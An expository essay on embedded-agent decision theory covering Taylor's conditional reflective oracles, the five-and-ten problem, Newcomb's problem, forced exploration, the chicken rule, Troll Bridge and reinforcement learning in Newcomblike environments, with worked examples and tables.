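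An evidential agent needs conditional probabilities, and a reflective oracle can return anything when the condition has probability 0. This is why the five-and-ten problem has two self-supporting solutions. The agent can't avoid this by first asking whether it is certain not to take the 10. As Taylor points out in a discussion of the essay, questions about whether a probability is exactly 0 lead back to the paradox. A program could take the 10 if and only if its probability of doing so is exactly 0, and then either answer would be wrong.

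### The definitions

Taylor's construction starts with a finite set of programs, each of which always halts and returns 0 or 1. A conditional oracle O takes four of them, m1, n1, m2 and n2. It should answer 1 if m1 is more likely to return 1, given that n1 does, than m2 is, given that n2 does, and 0 if m1 is less likely. Each oracle is a fixed list of answers, right or wrong, so there are finitely many. With three programs there are 3⁴ = 81 questions and so 2⁸¹ oracles.

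The randomness comes from drawing one oracle from a distribution Q over these oracles, and every program consults that same oracle. The *MIRIx Stanford report* had already considered distributions of this kind, along with a version of Selten's method in which the programs' calls to the oracle are slightly noisy. The workshop aimed to construct players who take account of correlations between their own acts and other people's, but it ran out of time before finding out how.

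Taylor then defines four notions:

- A distribution is *fully mixed* if it gives every conditional oracle a positive probability.
- Q *weakly leads to* Q′ if the answers drawn from Q′ are correct about programs that use oracles drawn from Q.
- Q *leads to* Q′ if the pair (Q, Q′) is a limit of pairs (Q1, Q1′), (Q2, Q2′) and so on, where each first member is fully mixed and weakly leads to the second. Q also leads to any mixture of distributions that it leads to in this way.
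- A distribution is *reflective* if it leads to itself.

The second definition needs a formula. Write P(m) for the probability that m returns 1 when the oracle comes from Q. Then Q′ must answer 1 with certainty if

P(m1 and n1) × P(n2) > P(m2 and n2) × P(n1)

and 0 with certainty if the inequality is reversed. This is the comparison of P(m1 and n1)/P(n1) with P(m2 and n2)/P(n2), after multiplying both sides by the denominators. If either condition has probability 0, both sides are 0, and Q′ may give any answer. The third definition removes this freedom, because under a fully mixed distribution a condition has positive probability as long as at least one oracle makes it true.

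### Why a reflective distribution exists

The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Suppose a rule assigns a nonempty, convex set of points to each point of a closed, bounded, convex region. Suppose also that any limit of pairs (x, y), with y in the set assigned to x, is itself such a pair. Then some point belongs to its own set. The distributions over finitely many oracles form such a region, so Taylor only has to check the conditions on the rule "leads to".

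The rule assigns a nonempty set to every Q because we can mix Q with a little of some fully mixed distribution. Each such mixture is fully mixed and weakly leads to something. As the added part shrinks, some subsequence of these results converges, and Q leads to its limit. The sets are convex because the third definition includes mixtures. Taylor added the mixtures for this purpose, without knowing whether they were necessary, and shows that the condition about limits still holds with them included. An earlier essay, *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, uses the same kind of rule to describe how the equilibria of a game change with its payoffs.

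"Weakly leads to" also satisfies Kakutani's conditions, so it has fixed points. The stricter rule is used because it has fewer fixed points.

### Why the agent takes the 10

In Taylor's version of the five-and-ten problem, the world is a program U that returns 1 if the agent takes the 10 and 0 if it takes the 5. A world can represent intermediate utilities by returning 1 with some probability between 0 and 1. The agent is a program A that returns 1 to take the 10 and 0 to take the 5. A asks the oracle once whether U is more likely to return 1 given that A returns 1 than given that A returns 0, and takes the 10 if the answer is 1.

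Let x be the probability that an oracle drawn from Q answers 1, which is also the probability that the agent takes the 10. The left side of the formula is x × (1 − x), because U returns 1 whenever the agent takes the 10. The right side is 0 × x, because U never returns 1 when the agent takes the 5.

| Chance of taking the 10 under Q | Chances that Q weakly leads to | Chances that Q leads to |
|---|---|---|
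| 0 | any | 1 |
| between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | any | 1 |

Always taking the 5 weakly leads to itself. At x = 0 the comparison is 0 > 0, which is false, so the oracle may continue to answer 0. But under every fully mixed distribution, x × (1 − x) is positive, however small x is, so the oracle must answer 1. The limit can therefore use only the pairs in the middle row. As x shrinks to 0, these pairs approach (0, 1) rather than (0, 0), so always taking the 5 doesn't lead to itself. The only reflective distributions are those under which the agent is certain to take the 10.

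This agent takes the 5 with probability exactly 0, unlike an agent that slips. Abram Demski, in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)*, describes it as "learning" from an infinite sequence of agents that explore less and less, none of which is quite like it. He also notes that the approach resembles Popper functions and infinitesimal credences. He thinks that using infinitesimals doesn't by itself solve decision problems, and that Taylor's contribution is a particular way of constructing the limit.

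### Newcomb's problem with a shared oracle

Taylor's essay doesn't discuss Newcomb's problem, but the same proof applies if the predictor is part of the world program. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent's code and reports the wrong choice 1% of the time. The copy consults the same oracle as the agent, so it makes the same choice. For any chance of one-boxing strictly between 0 and 1, one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000. Every fully mixed distribution therefore leads to one-boxing, and so does every limit of such distributions.

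The shared draw makes this possible. If the copy consulted an oracle drawn separately from the same distribution, its choice would be independent of the agent's. The box would be equally likely to be full whatever the agent did, so taking both boxes would have an expected payoff 1,000 dollars higher, and the agent would take both.

Demski uses limits like Taylor's to argue that causal and evidential decision theory agree under certain assumptions. One assumption is that only the agent's own decision, which may be randomized, influences its act. A shared oracle seems to violate this because it influences both the act and the forecast. Demski tends to think that such cases have been described with the wrong causal structure, and that the forecast should count as an effect of the act. A reader objected that two distant copies of a program can't each be an effect of the other. In *A Rationality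 Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), Demski calls the assumption the hardest to accept of those that remain.

Taylor's agent also has less freedom than one with a Popper function in how it values options it is certain not to choose. Suppose a coin flip in the world program makes the 10 genuine with probability 0.99. Taking the 10 is then worth 9.9 under every fully mixed distribution. The agent can't suppose that it would take the 10 mainly when it is fake, because only the oracle's answers vary and the coin doesn't depend on them. It regains this freedom when something else in the world also depends on the oracle.

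The limit doesn't help if the bad evidence comes from an option with positive credence. In the cosmic ray example where going right earns a reward, suppose the ray corrupts the agent's program. If the agent goes left unless the ray hits, going right still has a well-defined value of −998, so going left is reflective (as is going right). If the ray hits the wheels instead of the program, the agent compares the outcomes of its program choosing right and choosing left, and it goes right.

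### Three options

Taylor's agent can only find out which of two things is more likely, so she handles three options by splitting the agent in two. The first half either takes the first option or passes control to the second half, which chooses between the others. In games, this arrangement can fail because the first player never passes, so the second has no reason to choose well. Taylor expected the fully mixed distributions to prevent this, and presented a proof that the agent takes the 15 dollar bill when the options are 5, 10 and 15 dollar bills.

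She later added a correction. In her counterexample, the first half chooses between a payoff of 0 and passing, and the second half chooses between 1/2 and 1. In terms of the bills, this is a choice between the 5 and passing, followed by a choice between the 10 and the 15. The agent can become certain that the first half will pass and the second half will take the 10. Here is a fully mixed distribution close to that certainty:

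| First half | Second half | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Chooses the 10 | 10 | 0.9898 |
| Passes | Chooses the 15 | 15 | 0.0001 |
| Takes the 5 | Chooses the 10 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| Takes the 5 | Chooses the 15 | 5 | 0.01 |

If the second half chooses the 15, the first half has almost certainly taken the 5. Choosing the 15 is therefore worth (15 × 0.0001 + 5 × 0.01)/0.0101, or about 5.10, while choosing the 10 is worth almost exactly 10, so the second half chooses the 10. For the first half, passing is worth about 10 and taking the 5 is worth 5, so it passes. These choices stay the same as the probabilities in the last three rows shrink, provided that the last one stays much larger than the other two. In the limit, the agent is certain to take the 10 when it could have had the 15, although both halves want the same thing.

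Taylor calls this an irrational threat. The first half is in effect threatening to take the 5 if the second half chooses the 15, which would be bad for both. In the limit, the first half takes the 5 with probability 0, but the threat still determines the value of choosing the 15. The same mechanism supports cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a joint deviation is far more likely than a deviation by one player.

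Whether the agent can go wrong depends on the order of the options:

| First half chooses between | Second half chooses between | The agent can settle on |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 and passing | The 10 and the 15 | The 15 or the 10 |
| The 10 and passing | The 5 and the 15 | The 15 or the 10 |
| The 15 and passing | The 5 and the 10 | The 15 |

In the second row, the agent can take the 10 because it thinks it would choose the 5 if it passed. In the third row, taking the 15 is better than passing under every fully mixed distribution. But an agent that already knew which option to put first wouldn't need the oracle.

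A simple fix for the three-bill problem is an oracle that takes the whole list of options and returns the best one. A reader of *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* suggested this, and Taylor proposed something similar. The agent then asks only one question, and the three options are worth exactly 5, 10 and 15 whenever each has positive probability, so it takes the 15. But this doesn't help an agent that has to choose twice. The agent that can take a 5 dollar bill or open the drawer asks two questions at different times, so it can still leave the drawer shut because it expects that it would pick the empty envelope after opening it. Taylor considers this a serious problem for decisions made in sequence and for games in which everyone has the same payoffs.

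A commenter on *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* compares the problem to the folk theorems of game theory, which show that players who meet repeatedly can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including very bad ones, by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. The commenter suspects that something similar holds here. But given that a player performs an act of probability 0, she may be either the one being punished or the one punishing someone else, so it may not be possible for everyone to face the worst punishment at once. The commenter also points out the underlying weakness, which is that the construction ensures that the conditional probabilities exist but allows agents to behave insanely under conditions of probability 0.

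### Games between two such agents

Two conditional-oracle agents consult the same oracle, and each knows the distribution but not which oracle was drawn, so they can regard their acts as correlated. Suppose every combination of acts has positive probability. If a player valued one of her acts more than another, the oracle would have to recommend the better one with certainty, and the worse one would have probability 0, contrary to the assumption. So each player must value all of her acts equally. Conversely, if each player does, the formula allows the oracle to give any answers, and the distribution can reproduce itself.

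Spohn's Prisoner's Dilemma example, in which the players choose the same act three quarters of the time, passes this test. The players may also be certain to cooperate or certain to defect.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Swerving is worth 4 whatever the other does, and going straight is worth 5 if the other swerves and 0 if not. If every combination has positive probability, going straight must also be worth 4, so each driver expects 4. They would do better if each independently went straight 10% of the time, which would give each of them 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 4.05. The test excludes this because going straight would be worth 4.5 and swerving only 4, so each would want to go straight more often. The test does allow one driver to be certain to swerve and the other to be certain to go straight, provided that a crash is likely enough if the first one doesn't swerve.

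In a game with two acts each, the players can be certain of an outcome, giving all others probability 0, only if it is the limit of a sequence of distributions that meets two conditions. Each distribution must give every outcome positive probability, and neither player may strictly prefer their other act under any of them. This is the stricter version of Spohn's definition. It rules out the agents being certain that they will miss each other in Hi-Lo, but Ben can still be certain to lose at Matching Pennies. Causal agents with a reflective oracle would each show heads half the time, and Ben would win half the games.

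### Taylor's open questions

Taylor ended her essay with seven questions, and these examples answer several of them at least in part. The condition that each player value all her acts equally describes the equilibria in which every outcome is possible, but not yet all those on the boundary. A good outcome is not guaranteed in general. Two agents with the same payoffs can settle on the 10 instead of the 15, and two with different payoffs can settle on mutual defection, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. For a single agent, the proof for the 10 dollar bill extends to any problem in which the agent asks one question and only copies of the agent consult the oracle, but not to an agent that asks several questions.

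She also asked whether a mixture of two reflective distributions is always reflective, as it is for the simpler distributions used in earlier work. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a counterexample. If a coin flip decided whether both players cooperate or both defect, cooperating would be worth 2 and defecting 1, so the oracle would have to recommend cooperating every time, and the mixture wouldn't reproduce itself.

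Another question was whether the construction can cover infinitely many programs. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that it can for ordinary reflective oracles, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. For conditional oracles, the definition of "fully mixed" would have to change, because there would be uncountably many oracles and no distribution can give each one a positive probability. The last two questions were whether the approach can accommodate uncertainty about logic and mathematics, and whether it would fail on a version of the Troll Bridge problem, which causes trouble for agents that explore.

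A real program would also need a substitute for the oracle. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until the guess stops changing, though the program may never be able to detect that this has happened. The paper says it is hard to see what could justify the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle. Taylor's agent depends on an even stronger assumption in Newcomb's problem, where it takes one box only if the predictor's copy consults the same oracle that was drawn for the agent.

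## What happens if the agent is forced to try every option?

Taylor's oracle bases the value of an option the agent never takes on agents that take it less and less often. Forced exploration is cruder. It makes the agent take every option from time to time, so the agent can learn what each one is worth from the results.

### A coin flip in one round out of a hundred

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. On a random 1% of days, a coin flip decides which bill it takes. On all other days, it takes the bill it values more. It values each bill at the average of what that bill has paid, or at an initial guess if it has never taken the bill. Its guess for the 10 is 3 dollars, so it starts out taking the 5. But the coin makes it take the 10 about once in 200 days. The first time this happens, it gets 10 dollars, and from then on it takes the 10 whenever the coin doesn't decide.

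The agent never becomes certain that it won't take the 5, because the coin still picks the 5 in 0.5% of the rounds. So the desirability of each option is defined, and the agent has checked both figures. This costs the agent 5 dollars each time the coin picks the 5, or 2.5 cents a round on average.

The wait for the first 10 costs more, because it lasts 199 rounds on average and the agent loses 5 dollars in each. An agent that explores more often waits less but loses more per round afterwards. Over 10,000 rounds, the two losses total about 1,250 dollars if it explores 1% of the time, 1,000 dollars at 2%, and 1,250 dollars at 4%.

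The agent can also explore less as it goes on. Suppose the chance of a coin flip is 1/n in round n. The first million rounds contain about 14 coin flips, which cost an agent that already knows the better bill about 36 dollars in total. The coin flips never stop altogether, so the agent will eventually try both bills, but about one agent in 180 would still not have taken the 10 after 10,000 rounds. If the chance is 1/n² instead, the expected number of coin flips is less than two even if the agent plays forever, and it may never try the 10.

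Exploration also helps the agent that goes left because it thinks only damage from a cosmic ray could make it go right. If a coin flip sends it right in 0.5% of the rounds, a ray causes only about one in 5,000 of its trips to the right, so the agent values going right at 1.8 and goes right.

### The agent must not see the coin flip coming

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. If it knows before choosing that there will be no coin flip this time, and it is sure it will take the 10, its credence in taking the 5 is 0 and the value of the 5 is 0/0 again. The agent might also treat rounds with coin flips separately. It could then conclude that the 10 is worth 10 dollars when a coin picks it, keep its guess of 3 dollars for every other round, and go on taking the 5.

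One proposal is to make the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do. The agent then can't be sure of its act on any round.

Uncertainty from other sources is less useful. An agent may be unsure whether its hardware works, or only 95% sure that it is facing the five-and-ten problem at all. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the usual problem can still arise within that 95%, and that an agent considering an alternative should rarely imagine a hardware failure.

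### Why the agent has to take the option

An agent that can't work out in advance what it will do might seem to avoid the problem. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent can perform all the relevant computations. Logical inductors, which drop this assumption, are algorithms that assign credences to mathematical claims, including claims about what programs will return, and refine them over time. A logical inductor's credences behave like prices in a market where simple programs trade bets, and it sets them so that no trader can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one.

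*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how an evidential agent that relies on these prices can get stuck taking the 5. Traders can bet on what the agent will receive if it takes the 10, and they get their money back if it doesn't. Suppose one trader holds most of the money in the market. It bets accurately on the 5, and bets that the 10 would bring the agent almost nothing. The agent therefore takes the 5. The trader at least breaks even on its bets about the 5 and gets its money back on its bets about the 10, so it can do the same in every later round.

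If the agent explores, bets on the 10 sometimes count, and a trader that undervalues it loses money. The essay reports that the agent then takes the 10 in all but a small fraction of rounds. The agent has to actually take the 10 sometimes, because it isn't enough for the market to expect that it might. In a comment, a reader proposed adding traders before each decision who bet that every act has at least a small chance of occurring, but the reply was that this wouldn't cost the wealthy trader anything. Infinitesimal credences and imagined slips also fall short, since they can make an option's value defined but provide no evidence that would correct a wrong value.

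*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) proposes another way to limit the damage. Its agent chooses among hypotheses about how acts lead to payoffs. It rejects a hypothesis if the gap between the payoff the hypothesis predicts and the market's expectation given that the agent adopts it, multiplied by the probability of adopting it, is large. A wealthy trader can therefore do little to discredit a hypothesis that the agent almost never adopts, because the multiplier is close to 0. The agent then relies on the hypothesis's own prediction. This seems a sensible use of unreliable conditional credences, but the missing value comes from a theory of what acts lead to, not from the agent's credences given the act. The essay's proof that the agent does well also assumes that the true hypothesis is among the candidates and passes the tests.

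Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't remove the need to try the option either. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own acts along with everything else and choose by evidential reasoning. If the truth is among the hypotheses such an agent considers, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. But its observations can't separate two hypotheses that agree about everything it does and sees, and differ only about what it would get from the 10. If its credences are 60% that the 10 is a fake and 40% that it is genuine, the 10's expected value is 4 dollars, so it takes the 5 and its credences never change. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach an equilibrium in which each does best by its own beliefs, and this agent already does that by taking the 5.

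### A rule for agents that look for proofs

Some agents choose by proving things about their own source code. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and receives the amount on the bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, even though the 10 is worth more.

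The reason is Löb's theorem, which is about formal systems of proof such as the standard axioms for arithmetic. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". The argument goes as follows:

- Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find the proof.
- It then takes the 5 and gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
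- It doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because formal logic reads it as "either I don't take the 10, or I get 0".
- So if P is provable, P is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent finds this proof and takes the 5. A Popper function allows an agent to hold such a belief about the 10, but here the agent's logic requires it. Checking shorter proofs first helps in this example, because there is a very short proof that each bill pays its face value. Demski and Garrabrant warn that if the world is harder to predict, the proof of the actual payoffs gets longer but the misleading proof doesn't.

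For agents that reason by proof, the counterpart of exploration is often called the chicken rule. Under this rule, if the agent can prove that it won't take an option, it takes that option. Suppose the agent finds a proof that it won't take the 10, and so takes it. Its run is a finite computation that the proof system can check step by step, so the system also proves that the agent takes the 10. This is a contradiction, so if the system is consistent, the agent can't find such a proof.

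The system can't prove P either. It can prove that if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10. If it could also prove P, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, and we have just ruled out such a proof.

The rule assumes that the system is consistent and can verify finite computations. The agent must also search further for proofs about its own acts than for proofs about payoffs. Otherwise it might find P and act on it before finding the slightly longer proof that it won't take the 10. If these assumptions hold, the agent never has to carry out the rule, so the rule, unlike a coin flip, doesn't reduce its payoff. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that it will never have to carry out the rule.

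An agent with credences can use a similar rule. It takes any option it has credence 0 of choosing or, more cautiously, any option it has credence below 1% of choosing. With the 1% threshold, it will sometimes take the worse option, much as if it had flipped a coin.

### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem shows what can go wrong with these rules. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll who understands how the agent works destroys the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a coin flip.

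| What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Crosses for a good reason | 10 |
| Crosses for a bad reason | −10 |
| Stays | 0 |

Suppose the agent explores in 1% of the rounds and has no other experience of crossing. Every crossing in its record came from a coin flip and therefore yielded −10. The agent values crossing at −10 and never chooses to cross, although it would get 10 if it did. More exploration only adds to the evidence against crossing.

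If the same agent had started out believing that crossing was good, it would have crossed in 99.5% of the rounds. Only about one crossing in 200 would have been due to the coin, and the agent would have valued crossing at about 9.90. Each habit therefore produces experience that supports it, so whichever one the agent starts with can last forever. Recording why it crossed each time would not give the agent that stays the value it needs, because it has no record of crossing for a good reason and the value is again 0/0.

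An agent that reasons about its own program can't be saved by a lucky start. In the simplest version, the agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays if there is a tie. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent. Let Q be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". Inside the system, the argument goes as follows:

- Suppose Q is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
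- It crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays more than staying, so it has also proved "if I cross, I get 10".
- The system can check that the agent crosses, so it proves that the agent gets both −10 and 10. It is inconsistent.
- The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, the system proves Q, and the agent stays.

This agent acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe because it can't prove that its system is consistent. An evidential agent should be able to weigh the risk instead. If it thought there was a 1% chance that it would be crossing for a bad reason, crossing would be worth 9.9 − 0.1 = 9.8. But suppose that it gives credence 1 to whatever it can prove, and that a rule makes it take any option to which it gives credence 0. The troll now destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because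 of this rule. If Q is provable, the agent values crossing at −10, so only the rule could make it cross, and the troll would then destroy the bridge. Q is therefore again true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable.

The agent's credence in crossing is positive here, so Jeffrey's formula gives crossing a defined value of −10. The agent is certain that crossing would go badly, so it doesn't weigh the possible loss against the possible gain. It would stay and give up the 10 even if the broken bridge cost it only a millionth of a cent. Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes crossings that result from a coin flip. A logical inductor that explores might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 in nearly every round, and then find the proof that crossing goes badly and stop crossing.

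The agent expects trouble if it crosses, because it would cross only if something had gone wrong. Some people find this reasoning sane, but a chess player who thought this way would play badly. Suppose she can force checkmate in four moves by giving up her queen. She keeps it, reasoning that only poor players give up their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves. She counts the move as a sign of poor play only because she has already decided against it.

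The agent at the bridge is harder to fault than the chess player, because its belief about itself is true. It would cross only because of the rule. If it gave up the rule, it could again prove that the 10 is worth nothing. It could avoid both problems by letting its credences follow its proofs only loosely, but then it would do worse as its reasoning improved.

### What a random act is evidence for

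The troll treats a random crossing differently from a deliberate one, and a predictor may do the same with choices. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether the predictor can foresee the coin flip, for the same reason it depended on whether the predictor could foresee a slip.

*Two Major Obstacles* gives a version with the two bills. The agent gets the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward, say 100 dollars, if the predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. If the agent usually takes the 5, it gets 105. When a coin flip makes it take the 10, it gets 110, because the predictor still expected the 5. The agent therefore learns to take the 10. The predictor then expects that, so the agent gets 10 a round, or 5 when an occasional coin flip makes it take the 5. Taking the 10 yields 5 dollars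 more in every comparison the agent makes, but learning to take it lowers the agent's usual earnings by 95 dollars a round.

If the predictor could foresee the coin flips, the agent would get 105 whenever it took the 5 and 10 whenever it took the 10, so it would learn to take the 5.

The same essay argues that an exploring agent will end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. Suppose both begin by cooperating. When the agent defects at random, the opponent doesn't foresee it and cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2 and learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect this and defects too, so each gets 1, but the agent sees no connection between this and its own choice.

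Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They study agents that estimate the reward for each act, mostly take the act with the highest estimate, and revise the estimates as they learn. The reward may depend on both the act and the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's chance of filling the opaque box equals the agent's chance of one-boxing. One-boxing gives a reward of 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing gives 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty.

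| Chance of one-boxing | Average reward for one-boxing | Average reward for two-boxing | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.05 |

In every row, two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing, so the agent shifts towards two-boxing. As it does, its overall reward falls from nearly 10 to about 5.

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if no act has a higher expected reward, given that policy, than the acts it selects. They prove that if the agent's estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. In this problem, the only such policy is to always take both boxes. Estimates for acts outside the policy become accurate only if the agent keeps trying those acts. If it stops, it can settle on any policy whose chosen acts are all equally good, including any policy of always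 doing the same thing. An agent that has stopped exploring may therefore one-box forever or take the 5 forever, whereas continued exploration would end either habit.

This holds for a predictor that foresees only the policy. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't evade the prediction by randomizing. One-boxing then pays more on average in the long run, and the agent learns to one-box. But they think their own version is more realistic for artificial agents, since someone who knows a program's source code may know the probability of each action but not the outcome of each random draw.

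Sometimes the agent can't settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, suppose escaping Death is worth 10, meeting him is worth 0, and Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. An agent that flips a coin in 1% of rounds and otherwise goes to the city with the higher estimate never adopts this policy. While it mostly stays in Damascus, it usually escapes Death on its rare trips to Aleppo, so it switches to Aleppo. Then it usually escapes on its rare stays in Damascus, so it switches back.

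### Trying out a policy

In these examples, the agent learns the value of taking an option by chance when it wanted to know the value of choosing it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. If the applicant steals because of a coin flip, it may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee the theft or regards it as a freak event. These random thefts therefore suggest that stealing is profitable. If the applicant then decides to steal whenever it can, nobody will hire it.

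Bell and colleagues give a more ordinary example. A driverless car chooses between careful and aggressive driving at random each day, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. The record will probably show that careful driving is better. But if driverless cars are always careful and everyone knows it, other drivers start to cut them off, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than the record suggested.

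An obvious remedy is to experiment with whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values directly to whatever they choose. These learners normally end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, such an agent could one-box for a hundred rounds and then two-box for a hundred. It would find that one-boxing brings 10 a round and two-boxing brings 5.

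This is the right kind of evidence for an evidential agent, because it comes from cases in which the agent had adopted the policy. It takes longer to collect, though, because each trial has to last until the other drivers notice that the cars have changed and the reputation forms. A predictor that knows the agent is only experimenting may also not treat the trial as it would a settled policy.

### Choosing once, and options too dangerous to try

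All of this assumes that the agent faces similar choices repeatedly. If it chooses between the bills only once, it can't learn anything in time from a 1% chance of a coin flip. That chance still gives both options positive credence, so their values are defined. If the coin has nothing to do with whether the bill is genuine, the agent values the 10 just as it would if it allowed for independent slips. It pays the 2.5 cents without gaining any information. Someone deciding whether to emigrate can learn from other people who did, but she has to judge how far their experience applies to her.

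Exploration can also be disastrous. Suppose an agent makes a thousand decisions, each with ten options, one of which would kill it. If it explores 1% of the time by picking an option uniformly at random, it has a one in a thousand chance of dying at each decision. Its chance of surviving all of them is about 37%.

The agent could explore more selectively by picking a hypothesis about the world at random, with probability equal to its credence in that hypothesis, and acting for a while as if it were true. It would then never try anything it is certain would be bad. But if it has a 5% credence that a nuclear war would be good in the long run, it has a 5% chance of starting one. This method also doesn't help an agent that is certain the 10 is a fake, because such an agent gives no credence to any hypothesis that recommends taking the 10.

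The agent can't safely exclude every option with a terrible estimated value from its experiments, because the experiments are meant to check those estimates. If it excludes the 10 dollar bill because it thinks the bill is poisoned, it will never test that belief by taking the bill. To check an option like this, it needs evidence it can get without taking the option, such as a chemist's report on the bill.

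The proof-based rule does better here, since an agent with a consistent proof system never has to do the dangerous thing. But if the system is inconsistent, the agent can prove anything, including that it won't press the button that kills it, and it would then press the button.

### Optimism instead of coin flips

The optimistic rule, which values an option at the best payoff it could bring, also leads an agent to try options if the agent applies it to everything it hasn't taken yet. In the repeated five-and-ten problem, an optimistic agent values the 10 at 10 dollars, takes it in the first round, and gets 10 dollars. It never takes the 5, because the most the 5 could bring is 5 dollars. It therefore avoids both the 199-round wait and the later loss of 2.5 cents a round.

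An ordinary evidential agent can have reason to try an option without optimism if it has a reasonable credence that the option is good. Suppose the unlabelled button, which has a 1% chance of paying 1,000 dollars, does the same thing every time. Pressing it once has an expected value of −89 dollars, which is 99 less than taking the 10-dollar bill. But there is a 1% chance that the agent will gain an extra 990 dollars in every later round, so pressing is worthwhile if there are more than ten later rounds. If the agent is certain that the button costs 100 dollars, it expects to learn nothing by pressing, and only something like optimism will make it press.

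An optimistic agent tries options on purpose, so its trials can be better evidence than trials chosen by coin flip. Suppose it has been one-boxing, and the predictor forecasts each decision with 99% accuracy but can't foresee coin flips. Two-boxing could bring up to $1,001,000, so the agent tries it. The predictor almost certainly foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000 and goes back to one-boxing. If a coin flip had made it take both boxes, it would probably have received $1,001,000. But a predictor that relies on the agent's habits would fail to foresee the first deliberate trial, just as it would a coin flip.

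A single trial can also mislead the agent. If it has been two-boxing, it will decide to try one-boxing, because that could bring a million. One time in a hundred the box is empty, and the agent then values one-boxing at 0 and never tries it again. It can avoid this by adding a bonus to each option's estimate that gets smaller the more often it tries that option.

At Troll Bridge, an optimistic agent that doesn't reason about proofs crosses on the first day because it values crossing at 10. If the troll accepts this as a good reason, the bridge holds and the agent keeps crossing. A stricter troll might destroy the bridge unless the agent already had a record of safe crossings. No agent could build such a record, so it would be unfair to blame any learning method for failing to cross.

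Optimism is even more dangerous than random exploration when an option might be fatal. Suppose there are a hundred unlabelled buttons, and as far as the agent knows, each might pay $1,000. In fact, one is fatal and the others do nothing. An agent that explores at random 1% of the time has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of pressing the fatal button each round. An optimistic agent presses a new button each round and dies within a hundred rounds.
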